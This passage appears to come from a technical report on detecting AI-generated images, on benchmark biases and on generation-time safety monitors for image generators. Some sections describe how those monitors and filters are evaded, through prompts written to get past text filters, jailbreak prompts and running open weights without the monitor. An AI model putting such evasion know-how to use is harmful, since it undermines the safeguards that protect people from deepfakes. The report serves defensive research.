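Vesnin and colleagues illustrated the traces an autoencoder leaves with a drawing of black and white shapes that had exactly two colours. After JPEG compression at a quality of 50, the image had 121 colours, and 92% of its pixels were still pure black or white. After a pass through Stable Diffusion 1.4's autoencoder, it had 2,975 colours, and only 52% of its pixels were still pure black or white. With SDXL's autoencoder, the share was 5%.

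Of their classifiers, EVA-02 performed best on altered images. It examined ten pieces of each picture and caught between 92% and 100% of the images from each of twelve generators, while flagging only 0.1% of photographs. It caught 98.7% of the images from Midjourney 6. Light JPEG compression (qualities of 90 and 80) hardly affected it, but when the researchers shrank the images to half their width and height, recall fell to between 1% and 16%. The autoencoder's traces are evidently so fine that ordinary resizing can remove them.

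Liu and colleagues extended the method to generators without such an autoencoder. They sorted 21 generators by the last component, the part that outputs the pixels, and chose one example of each of three common types:

- For generators that end in an autoencoder's decoder, they encoded and decoded photographs with Stable Diffusion 2.1.
- For autoregressive generators, they turned photographs into tokens and back with Janus-Pro.
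- For generators that end by denoising pixels, they added noise to photographs and removed it with PixelFlow.

They then trained all of DINOv3's weights to separate the results from the original photographs. One version used only 300 photographs and 100 processed images of each type, chosen to be as representative as possible. Its accuracy averaged 98.8% over 22 test sets, including 99.2% on DALL-E 3, 99.0% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 98.0% on Firefly, whose design is secret. It also reached 98.4% on a set of pictures from Facebook, so the traces it uses seem to survive more handling than those in the experiment by Vesnin and colleagues. But many of the test sets share the same 1,000 photographs, so a detector that happens to do well on those photographs will score higher on all of those sets.

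The researchers needed to know how generators are built, but they did not interpret activations, and the finished detector does not run a generator. The detector did not need an exact match with the source generator. On images from HiDream, a recent latent diffusion model, a detector trained with HiDream's own final component was 90.5% accurate, while one trained with the final component of Stable Diffusion 2.1 was 99.2% accurate. Generators that produce the whole image in a single stage remain a gap, since Liu and colleagues put them in a separate category but neither trained on one nor built a test set for them.

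These detectors also differ in how they classify real photographs that have passed through an autoencoder. The DINOv3 detector by Cozzolino and colleagues still classified most of them as real, because it responds mainly to the effects of denoising. Vesnin, Liu and their colleagues trained their detectors to classify such photographs as synthetic. If a photographer's software used an autoencoder to compress or enlarge a genuine picture, their detectors would probably flag it, even though nobody had changed the scene.

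## Test a detector before relying on it

AEROBLADE separated Stable Diffusion 1.5 images from photographs almost perfectly in its own paper, but did hardly better than guessing when Huang and colleagues ran it on GenImage. Gaps of this size are common, and many come from the test images rather than the detector. Anyone choosing a detector should therefore test it on their own images. They should first check whether the real and synthetic files differ in some way unrelated to their origin.

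### How a detector can learn file formats

GenImage's photographs come from ImageNet and are JPEG files, most of them saved at a quality of 96. Its synthetic images are PNG files, a format that loses no detail. The photographs also vary in size, with most measuring around 450 pixels a side, while each generator's images have a single size, from 128 pixels for BigGAN to 1,024 for Midjourney. A detector trained on these files can score well by detecting compression marks, even on GenImage's test images, because the photographs and synthetic images there differ in the same way.

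Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, tested whether detectors rely on this shortcut. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on GenImage and then compressed the test images. At a quality setting of 95, where viewers would hardly notice the compression, accuracy averaged only 53.9% over all pairs of training and test generators. Nearly all the errors were synthetic images labelled real.

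Compression might have caused this by erasing the generators' traces, so the second experiment used only photographs, which have no such traces. A classifier trained on Midjourney images labelled 80.5% of uncompressed face photographs as real. After compression at a quality of 95, it labelled 94.8% of them as real, and at a quality of 60, all of them. The compression marks themselves must therefore have pushed the classifier towards "real". Image size also biased a classifier trained on BigGAN's small images, which recognised most photographs but did worse on those with a side of 100 to 150 pixels.

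Grommelt and colleagues then removed both differences by keeping only photographs with a quality of 96 and sides of 450 to 550 pixels, and compressing the synthetic images to match. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, yet ResNet-50's average accuracy across generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%. However, classifiers trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on Wukong, because both generators make images of 512 by 512 pixels and the shared size had inflated the earlier result. Correcting the bias can therefore raise or lower a detector's score, and can change which detector scores highest.

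The same split between JPEG photographs and PNG synthetic images affects other collections, including those used for DIRE and the CLIP detector by Ojha and colleagues. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports an extreme case in which all the photographs shared one JPEG setting and all the synthetic images shared another, so a program could have sorted the collection perfectly from the file headers.

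Detectors that need no training are less exposed to file-format bias. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, rebuilt AEROBLADE and ran it on 1,500 GenImage pictures. In one version, heavy compression raised the AUC from 0.740 to 0.762. The photographs had already been saved as JPEGs, so further compression initially changed them less than the synthetic images. Half of the rise disappeared when they first saved every image as a JPEG at quality 95, and BigGAN images accounted for almost all of the rest. On images without further compression, this correction changed the AUC by less than 0.01. File format therefore explains little of AEROBLADE's score, but this result doesn't apply to FRIDA, which relies on labelled GenImage files.

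Resizing mattered much more. When Zhou and Wang scaled every picture to 512 pixels, the AUC for BigGAN was 0.911, but at the original size it was 0.528. For Midjourney, the AUC was 0.834 after scaling and 0.989 at the original size. Enlarging a 128-pixel image makes it smooth and easy to reconstruct, which probably explains why AEROBLADE did so well on BigGAN in the GenImage comparison by Huang and colleagues.

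### A test procedure

1. Choose generators that the developers used neither for training nor for picking the detector's settings, and add photographs from the sources that the detector will have to check. Tasnim, Uddin and Malik (2025), in *AI-Generated Image Detection*, ran ten detectors on seven datasets, and the ranking changed drastically. FreqNet averaged 91.8% on a collection of GAN images and 1.6% on MNW, which covers 43 diffusion models. NPR scored 60.5% and 91.1%. A score of 1.6% suggests that the MNW test contained only synthetic images and that FreqNet called nearly all of them real. NPR tends to call images fake, which would help it on such a test and hurt it in a newsroom.

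2. Match the files. Save the real and synthetic images in the same format and quality, with the same spread of sizes. Compress them the same number of times as well, because a second round of JPEG leaves different marks from the first.

3. Fix the threshold before looking at the results, for example by setting it to flag 1% of a separate group of photographs. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) found that for most detectors the best threshold varied between datasets, so accuracy at each dataset's best threshold describes a detector that nobody could have used in advance. Some methods also need a check on direction. Zhou and Wang tested one that assumes added noise changes a synthetic image's features more than a photograph's. At one noise level the reverse was true of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong, with AUCs of 0.41 and 0.45. Less noise restored the expected order.

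4. Repeat the test after ordinary compression and resizing. Cheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *CO-SPY*, found that light JPEG compression cost two detectors of low-level traces about 17 points of accuracy, but cost two that rely more on an image's content only about 2. Apply each change to the real and synthetic images separately too, as in the audit that *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes. If compression lowers recall from 80% to 60% and raises accuracy on photographs from 80% to 100%, balanced accuracy stays at 80% and conceals the problem. *BIAS-ID* (2026) reports a shift of this kind in a detector called AIDE, and warns that the verdict of such a detector depends mostly on how compressed the file is.

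5. Include local edits together with their originals, since a detector that flags both versions hasn't found the edit. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, offer a useful model. They used GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 to make pictures from prompts, to recreate real images from written descriptions, and to edit real images. Their collection includes receipts, web pages and documents as well as ordinary scenes.

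6. Report recall for each generator and each kind of edit, along with the false-positive rate. In Zhou and Wang's test of the noise method, an overall AUC of 0.69 covered results from 0.41 to 0.93.

7. Use enough photographs. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector flags fewer than 0.1% of photographs takes about 3,000 of them without a single false alarm.

### WildAIGC-Bench

Most test collections contain images that researchers generated themselves or took from accounts that openly post AI pictures. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) instead draws its images from news events and online claims. Automated searches of news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media found candidates. Human reviewers then labelled an image synthetic or edited only if they had evidence about that particular image, such as an admission by its creator or the original photograph. They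 did not count a genuine photograph with a false caption as synthetic. The collection contains 600 synthetic or edited images and 638 photographs of similar subjects.

Yu and colleagues tested 24 systems: ten visual detectors, which return a score; six multimodal language models adapted for forensic work; and eight general-purpose multimodal models, which were asked to give a verdict on the image and a short reason. Average balanced accuracy was 58.0% for the visual detectors, 60.4% for the forensic models and 73.1% for the general-purpose models. The table gives percentages for some of the systems. Its second column shows average balanced accuracy over eight other benchmarks, on which Yu and colleagues did not test the general-purpose models.

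| System | Other benchmarks | WildAIGC-Bench | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Visual detectors* | | | | |
| CO-SPY | 71.1 | 53.5 | 33.5 | 26.5 |
| DRCT | 69.0 | 57.8 | 29.7 | 14.1 |
| PE-518 | 95.0 | 60.6 | 22.8 | 1.7 |
| OmniAID | 91.0 | 62.5 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
| B-Free | 86.9 | 66.6 | 36.3 | 3.1 |
| *Forensic models* | | | | |
| FakeVLM | 72.2 | 58.5 | 66.5 | 49.5 |
| UniGenDet | 77.3 | 67.7 | 45.0 | 9.6 |
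| *General-purpose models* | | | | |
| GPT-5.6-sol | – | 69.4 | 40.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | – | 77.1 | 57.3 | 3.1 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | – | 79.2 | 60.0 | 1.6 |

Yu and colleagues trained their own detector, PE-518, on top of a general vision encoder. Its training data included part of one of the eight other benchmarks, but without that benchmark its average would still be 94.4%. On WildAIGC-Bench it missed more than three quarters of the synthetic images. A better threshold would not have made it reliable, because its AUC also fell, from 98.6 to 56.6 out of 100. All ten visual detectors lost AUC, by 7 to 45 points.

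DRCT, which was trained on photographs that a diffusion model had reconstructed, fell less than PE-518 but started from a lower score. OmniAID, which uses DINOv3 ViT-L, fell by 28 points. Even good results for DINOv3 on freshly generated images therefore don't predict how well a detector built on it will perform on pictures from the news.

The general-purpose models may have done better because of their knowledge of events. Kimi flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, giving as its reason that the sign had survived the January 2025 wildfires. GPT accepted the picture because it judged the flames and terrain consistent with a real fire. Some of that knowledge may be memory of particular fakes, since fact-checkers had already published articles about many of these pictures. The models' prompt also included AI editing and enhancement in its definition of fake, whereas the visual detectors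 applied whatever definition they had learned in training. The collection also can't include fakes that nobody has exposed.

The systems often missed the same images. Of the 600 images, 222 fooled at least three quarters of the 24 systems, and eight fooled all of them. Gemini caught 45 of the 94 images that every visual detector missed, and B-Free caught 79 of the 240 that Gemini missed. Flagging an image whenever either of two systems does can therefore catch more fakes, but it also combines their false alarms. Only 35 of the 80 pairings of a visual detector with a general-purpose model had higher balanced accuracy than the general-purpose model alone.

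### Edits paired with originals, and cropped posts

Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 edited images. A system passed a pair only if it accepted the original and flagged the edit. Tossing a coin for each image would pass about five pairs, and only four of the 24 systems did better. Gemini passed the most, with eight, and PE-518 passed none. No system correctly judged both versions of a shopfront photograph from which someone had removed two parked vehicles, submitting the edited version as proof of having cleared a fire hazard.

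Twenty pairs are too few to rank the systems, but the scores indicate why they failed. B-Free scored the edit higher than the original in 13 pairs, yet classified both correctly in only four. In the other nine, its threshold was too high or too low for the scene. An examiner who had the original could compare the two scores instead of relying on a threshold, but could also compare the pictures directly. PE-518 scored the edit no higher than the original in 11 of the 20 pairs, so no threshold could have separated them.

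In a second comparison, Yu and colleagues tested 126 images that had circulated inside posts or collages, both with their surroundings and cropped to the picture alone. Cropping raised the visual detectors' average recall by 5.0 points but lowered the general-purpose models' average by 12.8 points. GPT's recall fell from 61.9% to 34.1%. The general-purpose models' loss depended on what the crop removed. Their recall fell by 44.8 points on the 12 images where cropping cut off both a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, and text about the claim. It rose by 1.1 points on the 35 images where cropping removed neither.

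In one case, GPT rejected a picture of a train because of a visible watermark from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but accepted it as news footage without the watermark. The 73.1% average comes from the cropped versions, so watermarks and captions contribute little to it. An examiner should give the whole post to a multimodal model and the cropped picture to a visual detector.

### Where generator activations fit in

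FRIDA classifies the activations of a frozen denoiser, but none of the 24 systems does this. Two of them use other parts of a generator. One of these, CO-SPY, passes the image through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and combines the reconstruction error with features from a general vision network. It had one of the lowest scores, partly because it flagged more than a quarter of the photographs as synthetic.

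*UniGenDet* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to reading a generator's internals. It builds on BAGEL, a model that can both generate images and answer questions about them. Its detector encodes the suspect image twice, with a general vision encoder and with the encoder from Flux's autoencoder, and every layer can draw on both versions. The generator's latents helped a little on the system's own test set, where removing the link to them lowered accuracy from 98.0% to 95.0%. On WildAIGC-Bench, UniGenDet scored higher than every visual detector and every other forensic model. But Yu and colleagues did not repeat the test without the link, and the systems also differ in size and training data, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether the latents were responsible for the higher score.

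The results are therefore not evidence for or against detectors like FRIDA. There is some reason to expect FRIDA to score poorly, since its accuracy had already dropped to 73.5% on newer generators, even with clean files and whole synthetic images. The strongest alternative to FRIDA, DINOv3 ViT-7B with a linear classifier, wasn't tested either. Comparing the two on these images would take fairly little effort, and until someone does, a buyer has no evidence that either works on pictures like these.

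### Falling recall on X

Community Notes lets users of X attach corrections to misleading posts. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) used the notes to collect 10,866 images from 2023 to 2025 that appeared to be AI-generated. For comparison, they collected an equal number of real images from the same years that had misleading captions. They ran three visual detectors and three multimodal models without retraining them. The table gives recall, in per cent, for four of the six.

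| System | Early 2023 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE | 74.7 | 39.3 |
| B-Free | 70.7 | 41.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.2 | 62.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61.1 | 45.7 |

False-positive rates stayed fairly stable, so the systems had not simply started flagging fewer images of every kind. Chrysidis and colleagues attribute the decline to newer generators, which are the most likely cause. Two other factors may have contributed. The multimodal models may have seen some of the older pictures in training. X users may also have got better at exposing convincing fakes, which would make the later images harder to detect even if generators had not improved.

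The labels come from keywords and a multimodal model, so they are less reliable than those in WildAIGC-Bench. A manual check confirmed 91% of the AI labels and 92% of the miscaptioned ones.

The false-positive rates matter as much as the decline. At the same default threshold, B-Free flagged 27.8% of the real images from X but only 3.1% of the photographs in WildAIGC-Bench. Labelling errors of around 8% can't explain that gap. More than 70% of the WildAIGC-Bench photographs come from the websites of three broadcasters, whereas images on X have often been screenshotted and repeatedly compressed. A platform that relied on the 3.1% figure would underestimate how many real images the detector would flag.

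### False alarms among 100,000 images

Suppose a platform checks 100,000 images, of which 1,000 are synthetic, and the detectors perform as they did on WildAIGC-Bench. B-Free finds 36.33% of the synthetic images, or about 363, but also wrongly flags 3.13% of the 99,000 photographs, or about 3,099. About 10% of its 3,462 flags are correct. Gemini finds 600 synthetic images and wrongly flags about 1,554 photographs, so about 28% of its flags are correct.

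In general, if a share s of the images is synthetic, R is recall and F the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

s · R / (s · R + (1 − s) · F)

If 1% of images are synthetic and recall stays at Gemini's level, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.6% for half of the flagged images to be synthetic. Raising recall to 100% without lowering the false-positive rate would bring that share to only 39%. A platform that checks every image therefore benefits more from a low false-positive rate than from extra recall.

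These figures are also less certain than they look. Gemini's 1.57% comes from 10 false alarms on 638 photographs. If those photographs were a random sample, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 0.75% and 2.9%. The share of flags that are correct would be 45% at the lower rate and 17% at the higher one. At the error rates B-Free had on X, only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

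Flags are much more reliable when a picture desk checks only images it already suspects. If half of those images are synthetic, about 97% of Gemini's flags are right. But Gemini still misses 40% of the synthetic images, so a verdict of "real" is weak evidence that a picture is genuine.

### Must detection get harder?

There is a mathematical argument that detectors will lose in the end. Let p(x) be the probability of image x among real photographs and q(x) its probability among a generator's images. The total variation distance measures how far apart the two are:

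TV = ½ · Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of real and synthetic images is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they have no images in common. With equal numbers of real and synthetic images, the best accuracy any detector can reach is ½ + ½ · TV. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) also uses this standard result. For example, suppose a detector can only check whether an image is grainy, and 60% of real images are grainy but only 50% of synthetic ones are. TV is then 0.1, so the detector can be right at most 55% of the time.

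Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* that if generated images have the same distribution as real ones (q = p), no detector can do better than always naming the more common class. Ordinary compression and resizing can make detection harder, because applying the same processing to both groups can never increase the distance between them.

The proof is sound, but it applies only if a generator matches the distribution of photographs in every respect, including sensor noise and other details that viewers never notice. Pictures that look perfect to people may still be easy for a detector to identify. DINOv3's AUC on PixelDiT, for example, was 100.

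Larger pictures also provide more evidence. Aczel and colleagues trained diffusion models on medical scans at three sizes, and detectors became more accurate as image width grew from 32 to 128 pixels. In another experiment, on 19 datasets of 32-pixel images, detection was easiest when the data were moderately complex. The generator copied very simple data almost perfectly, and in very varied data its mistakes were hard to tell from natural variation. These generators were tiny by current standards, so the experiments illustrate the argument but can't be used to predict when detection will fail.

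The decline on X doesn't show that the limit is near either, since those detectors were no longer being trained while generators changed. In *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection*, Pantsios, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) updated two of the detectors from that study. They used images from fact-checking articles and pictures from 19 recent generators, usually about 300 from each, and mixed in some earlier training data to preserve the detectors' existing abilities. Average accuracy rose by 9.1 points for SPAI and 8 points for RINE. But they split each new generator's pictures between training and testing, so any gain on those generators shows how well a detector catches up after a release. It may still miss the next generator's images until it is updated again.

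The argument is therefore right that detection gets harder if a generator keeps getting closer to the full distribution of photographs, but it doesn't establish when detectors will fail. Better-looking pictures are not necessarily closer to that distribution. Deliberately altering images can defeat detectors much sooner. In tests by Nebioglu and colleagues, it cut the accuracy of two commercial services from over 90% to about 55%.

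The limit also applies only to evidence in the picture itself, so an earlier copy of the photograph or the generator company's records could still expose a fake.

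## Monitor a generator while it makes an image

The company that runs a generator can check an image while it is forming and stop the generation. Researchers have built several monitors that do this, mostly to catch nudity and violence, but many deepfakes contain neither.

### Read a signal, then stop or continue

A generation-time monitor runs inside the denoising loop and works like this:

1. At a chosen step, copy a signal from the generator, such as the activations of one layer.
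2. Pass the signal to a small classifier, which returns a risk score.
3. If the score is above a threshold, stop and return no image. Otherwise continue from the same latent.

Stopping a request after step 15 of 50 avoids 70% of the denoising for that request. Suppose 1% of requests are unsafe, and a monitor catches 95% of those and wrongly stops 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 requests, it stops 95 unsafe ones and 495 harmless ones. This saves about 4% of all denoising, but five sixths of the saving comes from stopping harmless requests. Lower computing costs are therefore a weak reason to install a monitor on ordinary traffic. Better detection would be a stronger reason, as would wanting never to produce certain images.

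A filter that checks only the prompt needs even less computation, but it has to give the same verdict on every image made from that prompt. Liu, Zhang and Long found in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2026) that the same prompt can produce a harmless image from one starting noise and a sexual one from another. They generated ten images for each of 7,640 prompts about unsafe scenes. About 90% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image, but only 54% of the images were unsafe.

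### Why early steps fix much of the picture

In one demonstration, Liu, Zhang and Long gave Stable Diffusion a prompt about a girl covered in blood for the first denoising step only. They switched to a prompt about a dog on the grass for all later steps, but the finished image still contained blood.

This can happen because each step starts from the result of the one before. When the latent is almost pure noise, the denoiser can estimate only large, faint shapes. The sampler mixes these into the next latent, and later estimates build on them. One example can't show how often a single step is decisive, but classifiers can also use information from very early steps. In the same researchers' tests, a classifier applied at the first step had an AUC above 0.7 on three datasets, and performance peaked within the first ten steps.

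### Early U-Net features

Their monitor, Wukong, runs at step 10 of 50. It takes the activations just before the U-Net's last cross-attention layer, where the network normally matches each position in the picture with the tokens of the prompt. Wukong replaces the prompt with seven words for unsafe content, such as "violence" and "sexual", and calculates

F = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q contains one vector for each of the seven words, and K contains one for each position in the picture. Both come from the U-Net's frozen weights. The softmax turns their matches into weights that add up to 1 for each word. d is the length of the vectors, and V contains the information the classifier collects from each position. A small trained network converts the result, F, into seven probabilities, and generation stops if the highest exceeds 0.5. The method can therefore respond to blood in the emerging picture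 even if the user didn't mention it in the prompt.

Half of the training prompts came from the unsafe set described above, and the other half were safe prompts from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. GPT-4o-mini labelled the 76,400 images that SDXL made from the unsafe set, OpenAI's moderation model also assessed them, and people checked about 10%. On prompts written to get past text filters, Wukong's AUC fell from 0.955 to between 0.834 and 0.918. OpenAI's moderation model, given only the text, scored between 0.58 and 0.65 on those prompts.

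### The latent as a rough picture

Noise hides most of the picture in an unfinished latent, but a monitor can use the DDIM formula to remove the noise that the denoiser has just estimated and so estimate the clean latent, ẑ₀. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network to score ẑ₀ without decoding it into pixels.

Many newer generators use flow matching, in which the latent moves from noise n at time 0 to a clean latent z at time 1. The network estimates the velocity v of this movement, and the estimate of the clean latent becomes

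ẑ = zₜ + (1 − t) · v

Suppose one value of the clean latent is 1.0 and the noise there is −0.5. At time 0.4 the current value is 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.10, still far from the clean value. The true velocity is 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5. If the network estimates 1.4, ẑ is 0.10 + 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.94, already close to the clean value.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply an image classifier to this estimate in *InGuard*. They first trained the classifier on the latents of ordinary photographs, because encoding a photograph is 48 to 139 times faster than generating an image. They then trained it on up to 50,000 examples from the generators. The detector makes its decision at or just before the halfway point of generation, for instance after four of Z-Image-Turbo's nine steps.

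*FlowGuard* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the current latent, including its noise. A simple linear formula converts the latent into a rough picture of 128 by 128 pixels, and a filter then removes the fine detail, where noise is most disruptive. Each generator needs its own formula, which takes about 100 examples to fit, but the same classifier is used for all of them. Yang, Fan and colleagues trained the classifier on five generators and tested it on those and four others, using about 4,000 prompts. People labelled the test images.

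### Cross-attention maps

In *Detect-and-Guide*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for the part of the picture that matches an unsafe description. The words "nude person" were too vague for this. The U-Net's attention maps for them spread into the background and also highlighted a cat.

The researchers therefore adjusted the vectors for these words until the maps matched the outlines of naked bodies, using five unsafe and three safe training images. They used maps from the 16-by-16 and 32-by-32 grids because the 64-by-64 ones were too noisy. Any position with a value above 0.5 counts as unsafe. Detect-and-Guide then changes the noise estimate in the unsafe region to steer the picture towards a safe version, so the user still receives an image.

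### The difference that the prompt makes

Classifier-free guidance already runs the denoiser with and without the prompt at every step. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, subtract one set of activations from the other:

D = H(prompt) − H(no prompt)

Both passes start from the same latent, so the subtraction removes much of what they share and leaves the prompt's immediate effect. For each activation, the method, called CSTI, calculates the mean of D over all positions and its root mean square (the square root of the average squared value). If D is +2 at one position and −2 at another, the mean is 0 and misses the effect, but the root mean square is 2. Adding the root mean square raised average recall from 85.9% to 94.5%.

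CSTI takes these measurements at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, this gives 7,680 numbers, which a standard statistical method compresses to 128 before a linear probe scores them. Each generator and each type of content needs its own probe, trained on 144 unsafe and 256 safe examples. CSTI sets the threshold using another 200 safe prompts.

### Accuracy, false alarms and time saved

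Some figures below come from a retest by Li, Wu and colleagues, who ran Wukong and the detection part of Detect-and-Guide on the same five generators as CSTI. They set every threshold to flag 5% of 300 harmless prompts. "Near-miss" prompts are harmless prompts that closely resemble forbidden requests.

| Monitor | Decides at | Detection | False alarms | Saved when it stops a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
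| Wukong | Step 10 of 50 | 86–95% accuracy; 76–87% recall in the retest | 18–20% on near-miss prompts | 1.9 seconds instead of over 10 |
| *InGuard*'s latent detector | 44–50% of the steps | F1 0.3 to 1.7 points below a check of the finished image | Not reported separately | 50–56% of steps |
| *FlowGuard* | Step 20 of 50 | 74–91% accuracy | 8–28%, implied | 60% of steps |
| *Detect-and-Guide* | Every step | 43–60% recall in the retest | 8% on near-miss prompts | Nothing, because it steers |
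| CSTI | Step 15 of 50 | 92–96% recall | 5–8% on near-miss prompts | 61–72% of the time |

CSTI has the best results, but its own developers ran the comparison. They also designed it to flag risky prompts even when they don't produce an unsafe picture, whereas Wukong was trained on labels of finished pictures. Wukong was built for U-Nets, and two of the five generators don't use one. *Detect-and-Guide*'s average is low partly because Li, Zhang and colleagues designed it for nudity. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it caught 68% of the nudity prompts and 31% of the violent ones.

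Yang, Fan and colleagues don't give false-positive rates for *FlowGuard*, but their accuracy, precision and recall figures imply rates from about 8% on Stable Diffusion 3 to 28% on Qwen-Image, which would be far too high for a public service. Stopping generation early also makes detection less accurate, since F1 rises from about 0.75 at early steps to 0.95 at the last. The time saving they report, from 8.1 seconds to 0.2, covers only the conversion of latents into pictures.

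Only Wang, Li and colleagues compared their monitor with a classifier that checks the finished image, and the monitor performed almost as well. Liu, Zhang and Long describe Wukong as comparable to image filters, but acknowledge in an appendix that they did not compare its accuracy with that of the filters. Their measurements imply that generating a complete image takes about 7.9 seconds, so checking it presumably takes the rest of the "over 10 seconds".

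A company can also use internal features before denoising starts. *InGuard*'s second classifier examines the output of the generator's text encoder. It graded sexual content correctly for 93.0% to 93.8% of prompts, compared with 90.7% for a separate language model, and raised fewer false alarms. Unlike a monitor in the denoising loop, it can't distinguish between pictures made from the same prompt.

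### When the user uploads a picture

All five monitors were developed for images made from text, but deepfakes are often edits of real photographs. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how unsafe content enters an image during both generation from text and editing. A multimodal diffusion transformer puts the prompt, the uploaded picture and the image being generated into one sequence of tokens, and every token can attend to every other. The researchers averaged the attention weights between these groups at each step, using FLUX.1-dev for generation and FLUX.1-Kontext for editing.

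When a generator makes an image from text, it relies heavily on the prompt during the first three steps. After that, it relies mostly on the partly formed image, which it refines. When it edits an uploaded picture, it relies on that picture through most of the process, and the written instruction has less influence.

These averages come from only ten prompts, and a high attention weight doesn't prove that a token affected the result. An intervention provides better evidence. The researchers found unsafe regions by comparing parts of the emerging image with stored examples, then weakened the attention from those regions to the prompt and the upload. They also added noise to the regions' activations in the early steps. On 1,039 prompts designed to get past safeguards, the number of nude images fell from 449 to 97. Adding the noise at every step reduced the share of nude images further, from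 9.3% to 0.8%, so the early steps are important, but later steps also affect the result.

Editing was harder to control. When the researchers uploaded those 449 nude images, the unmodified generator produced 402 nude results and the modified one produced 151. A safeguard designed around the prompt can miss content that comes from an uploaded image, so a company should check uploads before generation begins.

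That check would not have stopped the White House's edit of a photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest, even if the editor had used a hosted generator. The original was an ordinary photograph that Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted, and an instruction to add tears is harmless in most contexts. A strong flow of information from the uploaded photograph isn't suspicious either, because any faithful edit needs it.

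### Unsafe content and deception

The monitors detect the categories their developers labelled. Wukong has the widest range, with seven categories that include hate, harassment and illegal activity. CSTI covers nudity and violence, *Detect-and-Guide* covers nudity, and *InGuard* covers pornography, gore and five cartoon characters. None has a category for believable images of events that never happened.

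Commercial safeguards have a similar gap. Ye, Li and colleagues (*False Claims, Credible Images*, 2026) wrote 1,000 false claims and asked four commercial generators to present each one as ten kinds of evidence, such as a newspaper page, a television broadcast or a documentary photograph. On average, more than 70% of these direct requests produced a credible image. GPT-Image-2 fulfilled 77% and Nano Banana 2 56%, even though both had identified every claim as false when asked. Ye and colleagues propose that a model check the claim before it makes the image. This might stop an image of a false election result, but a model can't check whether a private person was arrested last night.

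Better training of the monitors won't fully close this gap, because the activations depend on the prompt, the upload, the starting noise and the generator's weights, but not on whether the person pictured consented. Suppose a woman uploads a photograph of herself and asks to be shown at a party, and a former partner later uploads the same photograph with the same words, without her consent. With the same starting noise, the activations are identical, so any classifier that uses only activations must give both requests the same score.

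A monitor also cannot detect how someone will use a picture. The image of the elderly couple in Paris could have illustrated a short story. A monitor might have detected a street, two people in their underwear and the style of a news photograph, but not that somebody would present the scene as a real robbery.

If the prompt names a famous politician, the generator's activations may well contain information about who the image will show, and a probe could use it to trigger stricter checks. If a user uploads a photo of a private person, the activations may encode the face in detail, but matching it to a name requires reference pictures of that person.

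### Monitors and real people's likenesses

No one appears to have published a test of a generation-time monitor on the likenesses of real people, although companies may have run such tests privately. *InGuard* comes closest, with tests on Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa and SpongeBob. Its test prompts include lookalikes that the system should allow, such as a round blue robot animal without ears. Cartoon characters have bold colours and shapes that may be recognisable in a rough latent. Similar human faces differ in finer details, which probably settle later, so a monitor for real people might have to wait longer and would save less computation. Wang, Li and colleagues list privacy among the risks they have yet to explore.

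The reason may be partly ethical, because a realistic test would involve making deepfakes of real people. *VETO* (2026), which studies how to protect pictures from AI editing, examined defamatory edits using invented people generated by Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, to avoid involving real people.

Other work protects likenesses without a monitor. *No Way To Steal My Face* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) disrupts the identity features that personalised generators extract from a person's picture, so that the generated image no longer resembles that person. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes a registry where people record who may use their likeness and on what terms. A face recognition network turns the face in a picture into 128 to 512 numbers, and a program compares them with those stored for the registered face without revealing the stored numbers.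 A company could run this check on an uploaded photograph before the first denoising step. The registry would provide information about consent, which activations lack, but only for people who had registered.

Yang, Li and colleagues likewise consider their method best suited to content that is forbidden in almost any context. They recommend other moderation or human oversight when the decision depends on intent or use.

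### Who can run a monitor

Anyone who controls the program that runs the generator can add a monitor, including a company with a hosted service or a business that runs an open model for its customers.

The monitors described here leave the generator's weights unchanged, so a company can update or remove a monitor without retraining anything. *InGuard*, for example, attaches to the step in the program where the sampler receives the velocity estimate. But someone who downloads an open model can run it without the monitor, because the weights work equally well either way. This takes no technical skill and little equipment. In the tests by Li, Wu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a complete image in 2.7 seconds on a single consumer graphics card.

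## Inspect a model for memorised images, hidden triggers and likenesses

Even when nobody runs a monitor, an auditor can inspect the model for memorised training images, hidden triggers and signs that someone fine-tuned it to depict a real person. These are properties of the model, so one finding applies to every picture it may make later.

### Prompts that always give the same picture

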